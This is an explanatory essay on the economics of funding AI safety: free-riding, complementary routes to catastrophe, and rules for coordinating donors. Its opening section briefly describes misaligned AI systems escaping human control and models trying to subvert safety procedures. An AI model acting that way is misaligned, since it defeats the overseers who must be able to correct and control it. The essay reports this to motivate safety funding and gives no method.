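# Free-riding and coordination among funders of complementary AI safety work

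## Why one funder's best choice depends on the others

Foundations, rich individuals, companies and governments mostly decide alone which AI safety work to fund. But advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and guarding against one does less good while another is left unaddressed. So to judge what a grant is worth, a funder needs some idea of what the others are funding.

### Routes to catastrophe

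A *route* is one way an AI catastrophe could happen, together with the work that would block it. The best-known route starts with misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. At worst, such systems would operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) calls this outcome "loss of control". Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) mentions, works on this route by designing safety procedures that should keep working even when a model tries to subvert them.

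Someone could also use an AI system to help make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices do this.

Theft is another way around a model's safeguards. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Bengio and colleagues note that when developers publish the weights, users can more easily remove the safeguards and use the model unmonitored. A thief who copied secret weights would be in much the same position.

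Finally, governments can fail to make or keep rules that require developers to act safely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the US government. President Trump rescinded the order, ending that oversight.

The routes overlap somewhat. Stolen weights are dangerous mainly because of what the thief does next, which may well involve biological weapons, and good policy would help on almost every route. But the routes are distinct enough to ask how spending on one changes the value of spending on another.

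### Shared goods, complements and substitutes

Safety from catastrophe is a *public good*, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) defines as something available to all that people can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. Public goods invite *free-riding*, which means giving less because others will pay. The paper focuses on countries, companies and research institutions, each of which gains from the others' safety work without bearing the cost. A charitable foundation free-rides in a milder way. It relies on other donors to fund AI safety and gives the money it saves to malaria or animal welfare, where it expects fewer others to pay.

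Two goods are *complements* when having more of one makes the other worth more. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe a farmer who wants a lump of hardened magma removed from her land. Lifting it takes two people. If she measures their contributions one at a time, the first worker adds nothing and the second gets the lump lifted, although both do the same job. If she judged only by what the first worker achieved, she would hire nobody. A funder can make the same mistake about a route when nobody has yet funded the route that complements it.

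*Substitutes* can replace one another, so more of one lowers the value of the other. In AI safety, they are usually protections against the same route to harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) favours layering such protections, known as defence-in-depth, over seeking one extremely reliable technique, because an accident happens only if every layer fails at once. If a company already screens its model's answers well, training the model to refuse dangerous requests matters somewhat less. But the second layer adds little protection if the same flaw would defeat both.

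### Two routes, worked through

Suppose that safety requires the defences on both route A and route B to hold, and that the chances are independent, so that success on one has no bearing on success on the other. Write *a* for the chance that the defences on A hold and *b* for the chance that those on B do. The overall chance of safety is the product:

S = *a* × *b*

A grant that raises *a* by 0.1 raises overall safety, S, by 0.1 × *b*. If *b* is 0.2, the grant adds 0.02 to S. If *b* is 0.8, the same grant adds 0.08, four times as much. A funder of A therefore has to know what the funders of B are doing.

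Other funders' spending can change which choice is better as well as how much it is worth. Suppose A stands at 0.6 and a funder could raise either route by 0.1. If B is at 0.2, money on A adds 0.02 and money on B adds 0.06, so B is the better choice. If other donors have raised B to 0.8, money on A adds 0.08 and money on B still adds 0.06, so A is better. A funder who didn't know about those donations would wrongly choose B.

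Two independent layers of protection on the same route are substitutes, so improving one adds less when the other is more reliable. The route stays closed unless both layers fail. Making one layer more reliable by 0.1 therefore raises the chance that the route stays closed by 0.08 if the other layer holds with probability 0.2, but by only 0.02 if it holds with probability 0.8. When others fund a piece of work generously, a funder has reason to give more to its complements and less to its substitutes.

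*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out how someone in charge of the whole budget should spend it when the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. It assumes that each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a fixed amount that differs between risks. The best plan starts with the risk that has the lowest ratio of current survival chance to increase per dollar. For example, if the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% does more good than raising the second to 80%, because the overall chance becomes 3.6% rather than 3.2%. A dollar from any funder raises the ratio for the risk it is spent on, which strengthens the case for spending the next dollar on a different risk.

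Having one funder control all the money would not guarantee a good balance, however. In an experiment that Elga and colleagues ran with 783 people, each participant divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks. On average, they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to risks with poor odds of survival. Some of the imbalance among real funders may come from the same mistake, which better coordination would not correct.

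Economists and philosophers who study catastrophes in general have found the same dependence. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, find that a society facing several catastrophes cannot judge the prevention of each by itself, because averting all of them may not be worth the cost even if averting each one alone would be. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common estimates of the value of reducing one risk are too high because they leave out the background risk from everything else. For a funder of route A, that background risk includes the risk left by neglecting route B.

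### How strictly the routes complement one another

People disagree about this, and most conclusions about how to divide the money depend on it.

At one extreme, the routes are perfect complements and safety is a *weakest-link good*, whose level equals the lowest of its parts. Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023) model donors who value charities in roughly this way, with weights that differ between donors. The two-route example becomes this case if any world that fails on the easier route also fails on the harder one, perhaps because carelessness causes both failures. The overall chance of safety is then the lower of *a* and *b*, and a grant to the stronger route adds nothing until the weaker one catches up.

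By contrast, a funder who is optimistic about the present odds can judge each route almost by itself. If the defences on B already have a 0.9 chance of holding, raising that to 0.99 makes a gain on A worth only a tenth more. When the risks are this small, the total risk is very nearly the sum of the separate risks.

Work on one route may also partly replace work on another. A cheap, easily applied alignment method would leave regulators with less to do, and a government-imposed slowdown would give researchers more time to find one. The multiplication in Elga and colleagues' model also depends on extinction being final, because once one such catastrophe has happened, it hardly matters whether the others follow. After an epidemic that killed millions, however, there would still be every reason to prevent loss of control. Bengio and colleagues expect some safeguards to fail, so they include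 a role for societal resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it. Where resilience is strong, a failure on one route need not decide the overall outcome.

The product rule looks like a reasonable middle position for someone who thinks several routes are in bad shape, but it makes little practical difference for someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely. If the weakest-link view is right, most of the money in a lopsided set of grants can be wasted, and knowing other funders' plans is very valuable. If the risks are nearly additive, funders lose much less by ignoring one another's choices of route, although they can still crowd into the same projects.

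### Who the funders are

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest funding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organizes rounds of grants and took on Moskovitz as a second funder in 2026. Smaller funds pool money from several donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by the grant platform Manifund, lists funds including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Staff of AI companies also give individually, some from valuable shareholdings. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is building a programme on what it calls AI resilience.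 Governments also fund research, sometimes alongside private donors, as in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

These funders often fund the same organizations. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI names among its principal supporters Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

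### Three ways the money can go wrong

Free-riding leads to too little money in total, and so does a lack of interested donors. Coefficient Giving says the field is short of money, and estimates that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate in 2023 as on AI safety and security in 2024. That ratio shows that the field was small, but not how much money would be enough, and the organization was recruiting donors when it published the figure. Giving has grown since. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected a much higher total for 2026 than for 2025, though mostly from funders who had been in the field for years. More money would ease a general shortage, but it would do less for a route that none of the donors wants to support.

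**Funders who value routes differently can put money into the wrong ones.** Suppose two funders have $1 million each. One cares most about protecting model weights and the other about biological defences. Both rank policy work a close second, and neither sees any value in the other's favourite. By each funder's own reckoning, $1 million does 5 units of good on its favourite route and 4 on policy, ignoring complementarity for simplicity. If they act separately, each funds its favourite and counts 5 units. If both funded policy, each would count 8. Even if they know each other's plans perfectly, they need an agreement to reach this better outcome.

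Some evidence that real differences of this kind leave good projects without money comes from Coefficient Giving. It says that Good Ventures passes over some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. It also says it can typically point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. If all funders had the same priorities and could support the same groups equally well, they would have closed this gap. The estimate is Coefficient Giving's own, and part of the gap exists because some policy groups need money from particular kinds of donor. Disagreement can also be useful. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to expand its funding of technical safety work, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of it.

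Funders who do not know each other's plans can put money in the wrong places, even if they agree on everything that matters. *Philanthropic coordination*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two donors with $10,000 each and two charities that can use only a limited amount of extra money. If each donor picks a charity at random, there is a 50% chance that both pick the same one, which then cannot spend all the money well while the other gets nothing.

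When two routes are complements, funders who don't know each other's plans can also both decide not to fund. Suppose routes A and B each stand at 0.1, and one large grant would lift either of them to 0.6. A single grant raises overall safety from 0.01 to 0.06, a gain of 0.05. A grant to each route raises it to 0.36. If each funder will pay only for a gain of 0.1 or more, neither will go first, even though the two grants together would gain 0.35.

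Publishing plans can help funders avoid collisions and standoffs, but it can also encourage free-riding. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advises the funder Good Ventures on grants, was wary of posting frequent updates on how much donors had given to its recommended charities. It reasoned that if each gift led another donor to give less, donors would have an incentive "to try to wait each other out".

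## Economic theory: when funders give too little or to the wrong routes

Economists have a standard model of free-riding among donors. Each donor divides its income between a shared good and things that matter only to that donor (for a foundation, its other causes). Economists then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of gifts that no donor would want to change as long as the others kept theirs the same. This outcome can still be poor for the donors as a group.

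### When gifts simply add up

Two rich donors, Ruth and Omar, can each fund work on a single route to catastrophe. S now stands for an amount of safety rather than a probability, measured by their total spending in millions of dollars. Each donor's payoff, also in millions, is 20 × √S minus their own spending. An extra million from Ruth raises the value she gets from safety by about 10/√S million, which is more than it costs her until S reaches 100. She will therefore top up the total to 100, whoever gave the rest. Omar will do the same, so together they give 100.

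The *efficient* level is the one that gives the two donors the most total value after costs. Both benefit from every million, so each further million is worth 20/√S to the pair, and they would gain by giving until the total reached 400. They stop at 100 because each counts only their own benefit. Ten donors with the same tastes would also stop at 100, but the efficient level would rise to 10,000.

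Moving money from one donor to another does not help either. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved that when private donors pay for a single public good, shifting income among them leaves the total unchanged, even if their tastes differ. This is called the *neutrality result*. Each donor who gives sets private spending so that the last dollar spent privately is worth as much to them as the last dollar given. The private spending this requires depends on prices and the amount of the public good, but not separately on the donor's income. Across all donors, total income minus spending on the public good equals total private spending. At given prices, that private spending depends only on the amount of the public good, so the amount depends on total income and not on who has it. Each donor's private spending also stays the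 same, so any gain or loss of income changes their gift by the same amount. If Ruth loses $5 million to Omar, she gives $5 million less and he gives $5 million more.

The result requires that everyone affected was already giving, and that nobody loses more than they gave. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that larger transfers change who gives, and so change the total. They also proved, under very weak assumptions, that the model has exactly one equilibrium. Ruth and Omar's example leaves open who pays what only because neither of them wants more safety when richer. Donors who underfund such a good therefore have no better equilibrium to move to under the existing rules of giving, and would have to change those rules to do better, for example by matching one another's gifts.

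The same logic leads to complete crowding out, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature. If a government taxes donors and spends the money on the good they already fund, the donors cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. Taxing people who gave nothing is different, because they have no gift to cut. In one of the review's examples, there is one donor and two people who give nothing. If each of the two hands the donor a dollar, the donor gives more, and both may gain more than the dollar they lost.

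Most real donors are less calculating than this. Andreoni (1988) found in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* that, in the pure model, the share of people who give shrinks to zero as the population grows, which is plainly not how charity works. He concluded that a realistic model needs other motives for giving. He later studied one such motive, the pleasure of giving itself. A donor who feels it will not cut a gift dollar for dollar when somebody else gives more. A foundation that looks for the most useful way to spend its next dollar presumably has less of this motive, so the pure model may describe a funder such as Coefficient Giving better than most people.

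### When the lowest total sets the level

The level of a shared good can depend on the smallest or the largest contribution instead of the sum, as Hirshleifer (1983) explained in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The smallest contribution sets the level under the weakest-link rule, which tends to apply where each person has a veto over the total. The largest sets it under the best-shot rule. A published alignment method is close to a best-shot good, since developers need only the best one available. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) shows that in equilibrium one donor pays for the whole of a best-shot good and the others give nothing. In one of the paper's examples, the donor who pays ends up half as well off as the one who does not. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989)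 expected the most free-riding under the best-shot rule and the least under the weakest-link rule.

The weakest link should discourage free-riding, as an example with two routes, A and B, shows. Let S be the lower of the two routes' totals, and suppose for now that Ruth can fund only A and Omar only B. If Omar spends 60 on B, each million Ruth spends on A raises S by one until A also reaches 60, and any more does nothing. Each million up to that point is worth more to her than it costs, so she matches him exactly. She would also match 20 or 90. If he spent 150, she would stop at 100, because beyond that a unit of safety is worth less to her than the million it costs. Omar reasons the same way, so every matched level from 0 to 100 is an equilibrium.

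The best of these, 100, is also the efficient level. Raising S by one unit now costs two million, one on each route, and the pair gains 20/√S million from it, which equals the cost when S is 100. Neither donor can free-ride, because S falls by the full amount of any cut. Each donor pays half the cost of a unit of safety and gets half the benefit, so any increase that is worthwhile for one donor is worthwhile for the pair.

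The two funders have a coordination problem rather than a free-riding problem. Each gains a net 100 if both give 100, and a net 75 if both give 25. If both give nothing, they gain nothing, and neither can do better by giving alone. Hirshleifer thought people would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, but Cornes and Hartley point out that experiments have not supported this.

Even modest doubt about what the other funder will give can keep contributions low. Suppose Ruth thinks Omar is equally likely to give 25 or 100. If she gives 100, S is equally likely to be 25 or 100, which is worth 150 to her on average, for an expected net gain of 50. If she gives 25, her net gain is certain to be 75. So she gives 25, even though she would gladly give 100 if she were sure Omar would too. If Omar expects her to reason this way, he also has a reason to give 25.

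Such doubt can arise because donors do not know one another's circumstances. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link" Aggregator Function* models people who each know their own cost of contributing but not anyone else's. This model, too, has several equilibria, and even the best is inefficient.

The example also depends on the two donors being alike. Cornes and Hartley prove that, in general, the equilibria run from zero up to the level the least willing participant would choose if their gift alone set the level. Suppose Omar valued safety at only 10 × √S. He would never go beyond 25, and Ruth would have no reason to go further than he did. Even if they coordinated perfectly on the best equilibrium, they would fall well short of about 56, the level that would be best for the two of them together.

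Vicary (1990) extended Hirshleifer's analysis by letting people transfer income to one another. Suppose Omar values safety as much as Ruth does but has only $10 million. Without her help, S is 10. Ruth can give him money to spend on B, but she then pays for both halves of every further unit of safety, so she stops when a unit is worth 2 to her. That happens at S = 25, after she has given him $15 million. Both are better off than without the transfer, but S is still below the efficient level of 100.

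### When both donors can fund both routes

Ruth could achieve the same thing without Omar's help if she were free to fund B herself. But if both donors have plenty of money and can fund either route, free-riding becomes possible again. Suppose each puts 30 million into A and 30 million into B, so that both routes stand at 60 million. If Ruth takes a million off each of her two gifts, she saves 2 million and loses one unit of safety, which is worth about 1.3 million to her. Omar has the same reason to cut, and between them they will keep cutting until S falls to 25, where a unit of safety is worth exactly 2 million to each. They then spend 50 million in total, which they can divide between them in any way, while the efficient level of S remains 100.

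The outcome depends on whether the donors actually use their freedom to fund both routes. Suppose Ruth puts 60 million into A and Omar puts 60 million into B. Each spends as much as before and S is again 60, but now neither wants to change their gift. If Ruth gives a million less, she loses safety worth 1.3 million to her. If she wants to increase safety by the same amount, she has to add a million to each route, which is more than the gain is worth to her. Any level of S between 25 and 100 can therefore last if each donor funds only one route, but if either pays into both, only 25 can. Levels below 25 cannot last because either donor would gain by increasing funding for both routes alone.

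Donors confined to their own routes may reach the efficient level of funding, but they may also get stuck at zero. If they can fund every route, they avoid the worst outcomes but are likely to underfund.

AI safety funders are mostly free to support more than one route, so free-riding is the more natural worry. But some are restricted. Good Ventures does not fund certain policy groups, and a funder whose staff know one field well cannot easily judge grants in another. If success did depend on the weakest route, such funders might do well to divide the work openly and each take full responsibility for a part, so that none would be tempted to leave a shared route to someone else.

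### Fixed budgets and wrong guesses

Many funders have already decided how much to spend on AI safety and only have to decide where. These funders can't keep money back for other causes, but mistakes about one another's plans can still do a lot of damage.

Ruth has a fixed budget of 6 and Omar has one of 4. Both want to make the lower of the totals for routes A and B as high as possible. The ideal is 5 on each route, which they can reach in many ways. Ruth might give 5 to A and 1 to B while Omar gives 4 to B, or both might split their budgets evenly. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) describes the same range of possible splits for donors who share an ideal mix and can also keep money for themselves. If one donor moves some money from A to B and the other moves the same amount from B to A, the totals are unchanged. The theory therefore determines what the totals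 should be, but such donors still have to work out who pays for what.

Now suppose Ruth wrongly expects Omar to put all his money into A. She gives 1 to A and 5 to B, which would bring both totals to 5. But Omar gives his 4 to B, perhaps because he expects Ruth to put 5 into A. The totals are then 1 for A and 9 for B, so S is 1 instead of 5. They have wasted most of the money even though neither is selfish, they don't disagree, and each chose the best gift given what they expected the other to do.

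Ruth would have done better to ignore Omar and split her 6 evenly, which would have made the totals 3 and 7, for an S of 3. A funder who adjusts its grants to a bad guess about others can therefore get a worse result than one who makes no adjustment. If Omar had seen Ruth's grants before making his own, he could have put his 4 into A and fully corrected the mistake.

Funders who share aims can allocate their money well without coordinating, provided each correctly predicts what the others will give. Kamo (2008), in *Nash Equilibrium Allocations of Multiple Public Goods*, studies donors who have fixed budgets and care only about public goods. If they all have the same preferences, the total given to each good is the same in every equilibrium, and no other division of the money would suit them better. With only two goods, even donors with different preferences reach an equilibrium where no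 change would make all of them better off.

With three goods, disagreement between donors can leave everyone worse off than necessary. One of Kamo's examples can be applied to policy work, the protection of model weights and biological defences. Ruth has a budget of 2 and Omar a budget of 1. In equilibrium each area gets 1, with Ruth paying for policy and weight protection and Omar for biological defences. Ruth then values additional policy work or weight protection at 10 per unit, and biological defences at 4. Omar values policy and biological defences at 10 and weight protection at 4. Neither gains by acting alone to move money into policy, since each would give up something they value just as much. But if Ruth moves 0.1 from weight protection to policy and Omar moves 0.1 from biological defences to policy, each gains about half a unit of value. Policy is the area they both care about most,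 and it gets too little because each donor ignores its value to the other.

Cornes and Itaya find that donors who can also keep money for other purposes generally give too little in total and fund the wrong mix. In their example, one donor wants twice as much of good X as of good Y, and the other wants the reverse. When their incomes are fairly similar, each funds only the good they prefer. When the donor who prefers Y has between two thirds and eight ninths of their combined income, the two donors together provide exactly twice as much Y as X, as that donor wants. An extra dollar spent on X would then be worth $2 to the pair, and an extra dollar spent on Y would be worth $1.25. Both goods are therefore underfunded, X more so. Both donors could gain by moving some money from Y to X if the poorer one compensated the richer one.

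This case bears on AI safety because one funder is much larger than most others. Smaller funders may believe they are correcting its choices when they are only saving it money. In the example, if a little wealth moves from the richer donor to the poorer one, and the poorer donor gives more to X, the richer donor gives less to X and the totals stay the same. To change the mix, the smaller donor has to be big enough to fund X alone, so that the larger one is no longer giving anything to X that it could withdraw.

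The neutrality result can also hold when donors fund different routes. Warr's proof does not extend directly to several public goods, because donors may give to different ones. But Faias and colleagues, drawing on later work by Cornes and Itaya, explain that a donor who funds two goods can link the people who fund only one of them. Suppose Ruth funds only A, Omar funds only B, and Lena funds both. If some of Ruth's income goes to Omar, Ruth gives less to A and Omar gives more to B. Lena then moves money from B to A, and both totals return to their original levels. In AI safety, a large, flexible funder could have the same effect. It would fill gaps that others left, but it would also undo their attempts to change the mix of work. Without such a funder, redistributing money among donors can change that mix.

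### When the routes partly replace one another

Few people think that AI safety is exactly as good as its weakest route. Cornes and Hartley cover the cases in between with a formula in which a single number, ρ, sets how well one route can stand in for another. With totals *a* and *b* on two equally important routes, it can take the form

S = ((*a*^ρ + *b*^ρ) / 2)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is 1, S is the average of the two totals, and the routes are perfect substitutes. As ρ falls to 0, S approaches √(*a* × *b*), which is closely related to the product rule in the previous section. As ρ falls further, S approaches the lower of the two totals.

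Imbalance does less harm when the routes can partly replace each other. Ruth and Omar's totals of 1 and 9 gave an S of 1 under the weakest-link rule. They give 3 under √(*a* × *b*) and 5 under the average, the same as an even split would give.

The results about how much people give also change, and they change suddenly. Cornes and Hartley show that for any ρ below 1, the model has a single equilibrium, apart from the case where nobody gives. In the earlier version where Ruth funds only A and Omar only B, with no fixed budgets, another million on either route raises S by half a unit when the two totals are equal, whatever ρ is. Ruth therefore stops when half of 10/√S equals 1, at S = 25. The efficient level is still 100, so confining the donors to separate routes no longer prevents free-riding. They reach 25 whether they are confined or not.

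This happens because the good equilibrium at 100 depended on the sharp corner in the weakest-link rule. Under the exact rule, S falls by a whole unit if Ruth gives a million less than Omar. Once the corner is even slightly rounded, her first small cut lowers S by only about half a unit for every million she saves. She therefore trims her gift, Omar trims his in response, and they continue until they reach 25. More participants make the shortfall larger. With four donors on four routes, the same calculation gives an equilibrium of 6.25, although the efficient level is still 100.

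This is a serious objection to the hopeful reading of the weakest-link model, but how much it matters in practice is less clear. When the routes are almost perfect complements, the first trim is small and Ruth gains very little from it. Donors who had agreed on 100 might not bother to trim, especially if they expected the other side to respond.

Partial complementarity also changes how donors react to one another. Gifts are *strategic substitutes* when a larger gift from one donor leads another to give less, and *strategic complements* when it leads the other to give more. Cornes and Hartley describe two opposing forces. If Omar spends more on B, Ruth has less need to pay for safety because she already has more of it, but each dollar she spends on A also becomes more productive. She gives less when the routes are good substitutes and more when they are strong enough complements, which in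 this example means whenever ρ is below one half.

A government grant can cause both reactions at once. Suppose S is √(*a* × *b*), Ruth gives 25 to A, Omar gives 25 to B, and the government then puts 100 into B. That is more than Omar would ever want to spend there, so he stops giving, and 25 of the government's money replaces his. Ruth raises her gift to A from 25 to about 40, because the extra money for B makes funding A more worthwhile. S rises from 25 to about 63. If the government had put 10 into A instead, Ruth would have cut her own gift by 10, and nothing else would have changed.

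Omar could now put the money he has saved into A, if his foundation allowed it. But he and Ruth both want the total on A to be about 40, so every million he put in would lead her to take one out.

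## Economic theory: rules for dividing several donors' money

In the previous section, Ruth and Omar wasted most of a fixed $10 million because each guessed wrongly what the other would fund. Economists and computer scientists have designed rules that would save donors from having to guess. Each donor states preferences or makes an offer, and the rule determines how much each cause receives. Most of these rules come with a proof that they work well, but some of the best-known proofs assume that the value of one cause does not depend on the funding of another.

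### Donors who care about their worst-funded cause

Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023), in *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, start from the opposite assumption. Each donor gives every cause a weight, which is zero for causes the donor does not support. The donor's *utility*, a number for how satisfied they are, depends only on the cause that has the least money for its weight:

utility = the lowest value of (funding ÷ weight) among the causes the donor supports

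A donor who gives policy work a weight of 2 and biological defences a weight of 1 wants policy to receive twice as much. If policy has $6 million and biological defences have $2 million, dividing each amount in millions by its weight gives 3 and 2. The donor's utility is the smaller number, 2, so more money for policy would not raise it. This is the weakest-link rule again, except that donors can disagree about which causes matter and how much each one needs.

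An *equilibrium distribution* is a division of the combined money in which no donor could raise their own utility by moving their own contribution. A distribution is in equilibrium exactly when each donor pays only for causes that have the lowest ratio among those the donor supports. A donor who was paying for a better-funded cause could gain by spreading a little of that money across the worst-funded ones. A donor who already pays only for the worst-funded causes cannot move money without cutting one of them. Brandt and colleagues propose a rule that computes the equilibrium distribution from the donors' weights and budgets.

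Their opening example has donations of $900 and $100. In an AI safety version, a funder with $9 million supports the protection of model weights, biological defences and policy work. Another, with $1 million, supports policy work and research on controlling misaligned AI. Each weights its causes equally. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| | Model weights | Biological defences | Policy | Control research |
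|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each funder splits its budget evenly | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Equilibrium distribution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

When both funders split their money evenly, the smaller funder puts half its money into policy, where it raises neither funder's utility. The larger funder's utility is 3 whether policy has 3 or 3.5, and the smaller funder's is only 0.5 because control research has so little money. Under the rule, the smaller funder pays only for control research, which doubles its utility and leaves the larger funder's unchanged.

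### Why nobody can improve on the division

The equilibrium distribution is efficient, meaning that no other way of spending the same total can make one donor better off without making another worse off. Under any other distribution, a donor's utility cannot grow by a larger factor than the funding of any cause the donor was paying for, because each of those causes was already among the donor's worst-funded. Averaged over all the dollars in the equilibrium, the factor by which each dollar's cause grows is at most 1, because the total has not changed. The average factor by which donors' utilities grow, weighted by budget, is therefore also at most 1, so one donor can gain only if another loses.

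By the same argument, the equilibrium maximizes a weighted product of the utilities, in which each donor's utility is raised to the power of their budget. In the example, this product is *u*₁⁹ × *u*₂, where *u*₁ is the larger funder's utility. Suppose an administrator moved $0.1 million from each of the larger funder's three causes to control research. The smaller funder's utility would rise by 30% and the larger funder's would fall by about 3%, but the product would fall by about 4%, because the larger funder's utility is raised to the ninth power.

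Only one division can have the highest product. If two tied, averaging them would give every donor at least the average of their two utilities, which would raise the product unless each donor's utility was the same in both. Tied divisions must therefore give each donor the same utility, and those utilities determine the funding. Each cause must get exactly what its most demanding supporter requires, because spreading any surplus over all the causes would make everyone better off. The totals are therefore unique, although donors who share several causes may still have to settle who pays for which.

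Brandt and colleagues also prove that no group of donors can gain by misreporting their weights, because any lie that changes the division hurts at least one of the liars. Suppose a group lies and some causes lose money as a result. Every donor who would have paid for those causes under honest reports is worse off, because the causes were already among the worst-funded for that donor. If any of these donors belong to the group, the lie has hurt one of the liars. If none do, they all reported honestly, so the rule now puts their entire budgets into causes that are worst-funded for them, which can only be causes that lost money. Those causes then receive at least as much in total as before, which contradicts the assumption that they all lost money.

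### Reaching it without a central body

Brandt and colleagues show that donors can reach the same division without handing their money or their preferences to anyone. The donors take turns, each rearranging their own gifts to suit themselves given what the others are currently giving. They need to know how much each cause is receiving but not what other donors want, so the recipients only need to disclose their income.

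Suppose Ruth supports routes A and B, Omar supports B and C, and each has $3 million. If both split their money evenly, A gets $1.5 million, B gets $3 million and C gets $1.5 million. Ruth then moves money from B to A until both routes have $2.25 million. Omar responds by moving money from B to C until both have about $1.88 million, and Ruth then evens out A and B at about $2.06 million each. The totals soon settle very close to $2 million each.

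Taking turns matters because simultaneous corrections can overshoot. In the earlier case, Ruth had 6, Omar had 4, and their wrong guesses put 1 into A and 9 into B. If both corrected the mistake at once, Ruth would put 5 into A and 1 into B, Omar would put all 4 into A, and the totals would be 9 and 1. Another simultaneous correction would return the totals to 1 and 9. Donors also have to make these changes while their gifts are still plans, since a charity will rarely return a grant so that the funder can send it elsewhere.

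### Weaker complements and substitutes

These results depend on the causes being perfect complements. Brandt and colleagues show that efficiency and honest reporting both fail for *Cobb-Douglas* preferences, a milder kind of complementarity in which a donor's utility comes from multiplying the causes' funding levels together, much as the product rule multiplies chances of success.

In the three-route example, let Ruth's utility be *a* × *b* and Omar's *b* × *c*. If each donor decides how to divide their own money, the totals again settle at 2, 2 and 2, and each has a utility of 4. An even split, with totals of 1.5, 3 and 1.5, would have given each of them 4.5. As in Kamo's example, the route they both care about gets too little. Under the weakest-link rule, the even split was worse, giving each of them 1.5 instead of 2.

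An administrator could impose the even split by maximizing the product of the donors' utilities, but donors could then gain by misreporting their preferences. If Ruth exaggerated her interest in A so that the administrator put 2.25 of her money there and only 0.75 into B, her true utility would rise from 4.5 to about 5.1, while Omar's would fall to about 3.4. So anyone who thinks the chances on different routes multiply cannot rely on the theorems for the equilibrium rule, even though the product rule, like the weakest-link rule, describes complements.

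Dividing the money is harder when donors see causes as substitutes, meaning that each donor approves of some causes and cares only about the total that goes to them. Brandt and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Brandl and co-authors that no rule for these donors can have three properties at once: efficiency, no reward for lying, and a guarantee to every donor that some money will go to a cause they approve of.

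*Funding Public Projects* (2020) recommends maximizing the product of utilities for these donors too, largely because it gives them a strong incentive to take part. But *Fair mixing* (2017) finds that donors can sometimes gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences. Suppose Ruth approves of A and B, Omar only of B, Lena only of C, and Tomas of A and C, and each gives $1 million. If all are honest, the rule gives $2 million each to B and C, so causes Ruth likes get $2 million. If she claims to approve only of A, the rule gives $1.5 million to A, $1 million to B and $1.5 million to C, so causes she likes get $2.5 million. She gains by hiding her approval of B because Omar's approval still directs money there. A donor who cared about the lower of the amounts given to A and B would not have wanted A to gain at B's expense.

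In AI safety, a rule could therefore get funders to answer honestly about how to divide money between routes, if the routes are close to perfect complements. The same rule could still give funders a reason to exaggerate when it divides the money for one route among groups working on rival defences.

### Offers that depend on other offers

A donor can make a gift conditional on other gifts instead of reporting preferences to a rule. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in *Expressive Negotiation over Donations to Charities*. Two donors each value $1 given to a charity at $0.75, so neither will give the dollar alone. If they agree to pay $0.50 each, both gain $0.25.

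Ordinary matching offers can achieve this when one donor matches and the other just gives. If both offer to match, it is unclear what each owes. Conitzer and Sandholm solve this by having each donor submit a bid stating the most they would pay for each possible combination of totals across the charities. A central program then finds payments that cover the grants without charging any donor more than their bid, and chooses the outcome that does best by some measure, such as the total given.

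This suits complements well. In the weakest-link example where Ruth funds only A and Omar only B, every matched level from 0 to 100 was an equilibrium, and they could stay at a low one if each doubted that the other would give more. Ruth and Omar could now each bid to pay as much as the lower of the two totals, up to 100. Every matched level up to 100 would satisfy both bids, and the program would choose 100 because it has the highest total.

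Conitzer and Sandholm mostly use bids that would not allow this. To keep bids short, they assume that a donor's benefit from one charity is independent of what other charities receive. Their general format has no such limit, but listing a separate amount for every combination of totals soon becomes impractical. They also prove that finding even an approximately best outcome can be computationally intractable when donors set all-or-nothing thresholds, but the problem is tractable when each donor's benefits and willingness to pay have diminishing returns. A weakest-link bid would fit the tractable case, because a program can represent "the lower of A and B" with two simple limits, one for each route. The product of two totals is harder to fit. With only a handful of large funders, a computer could probably handle either.

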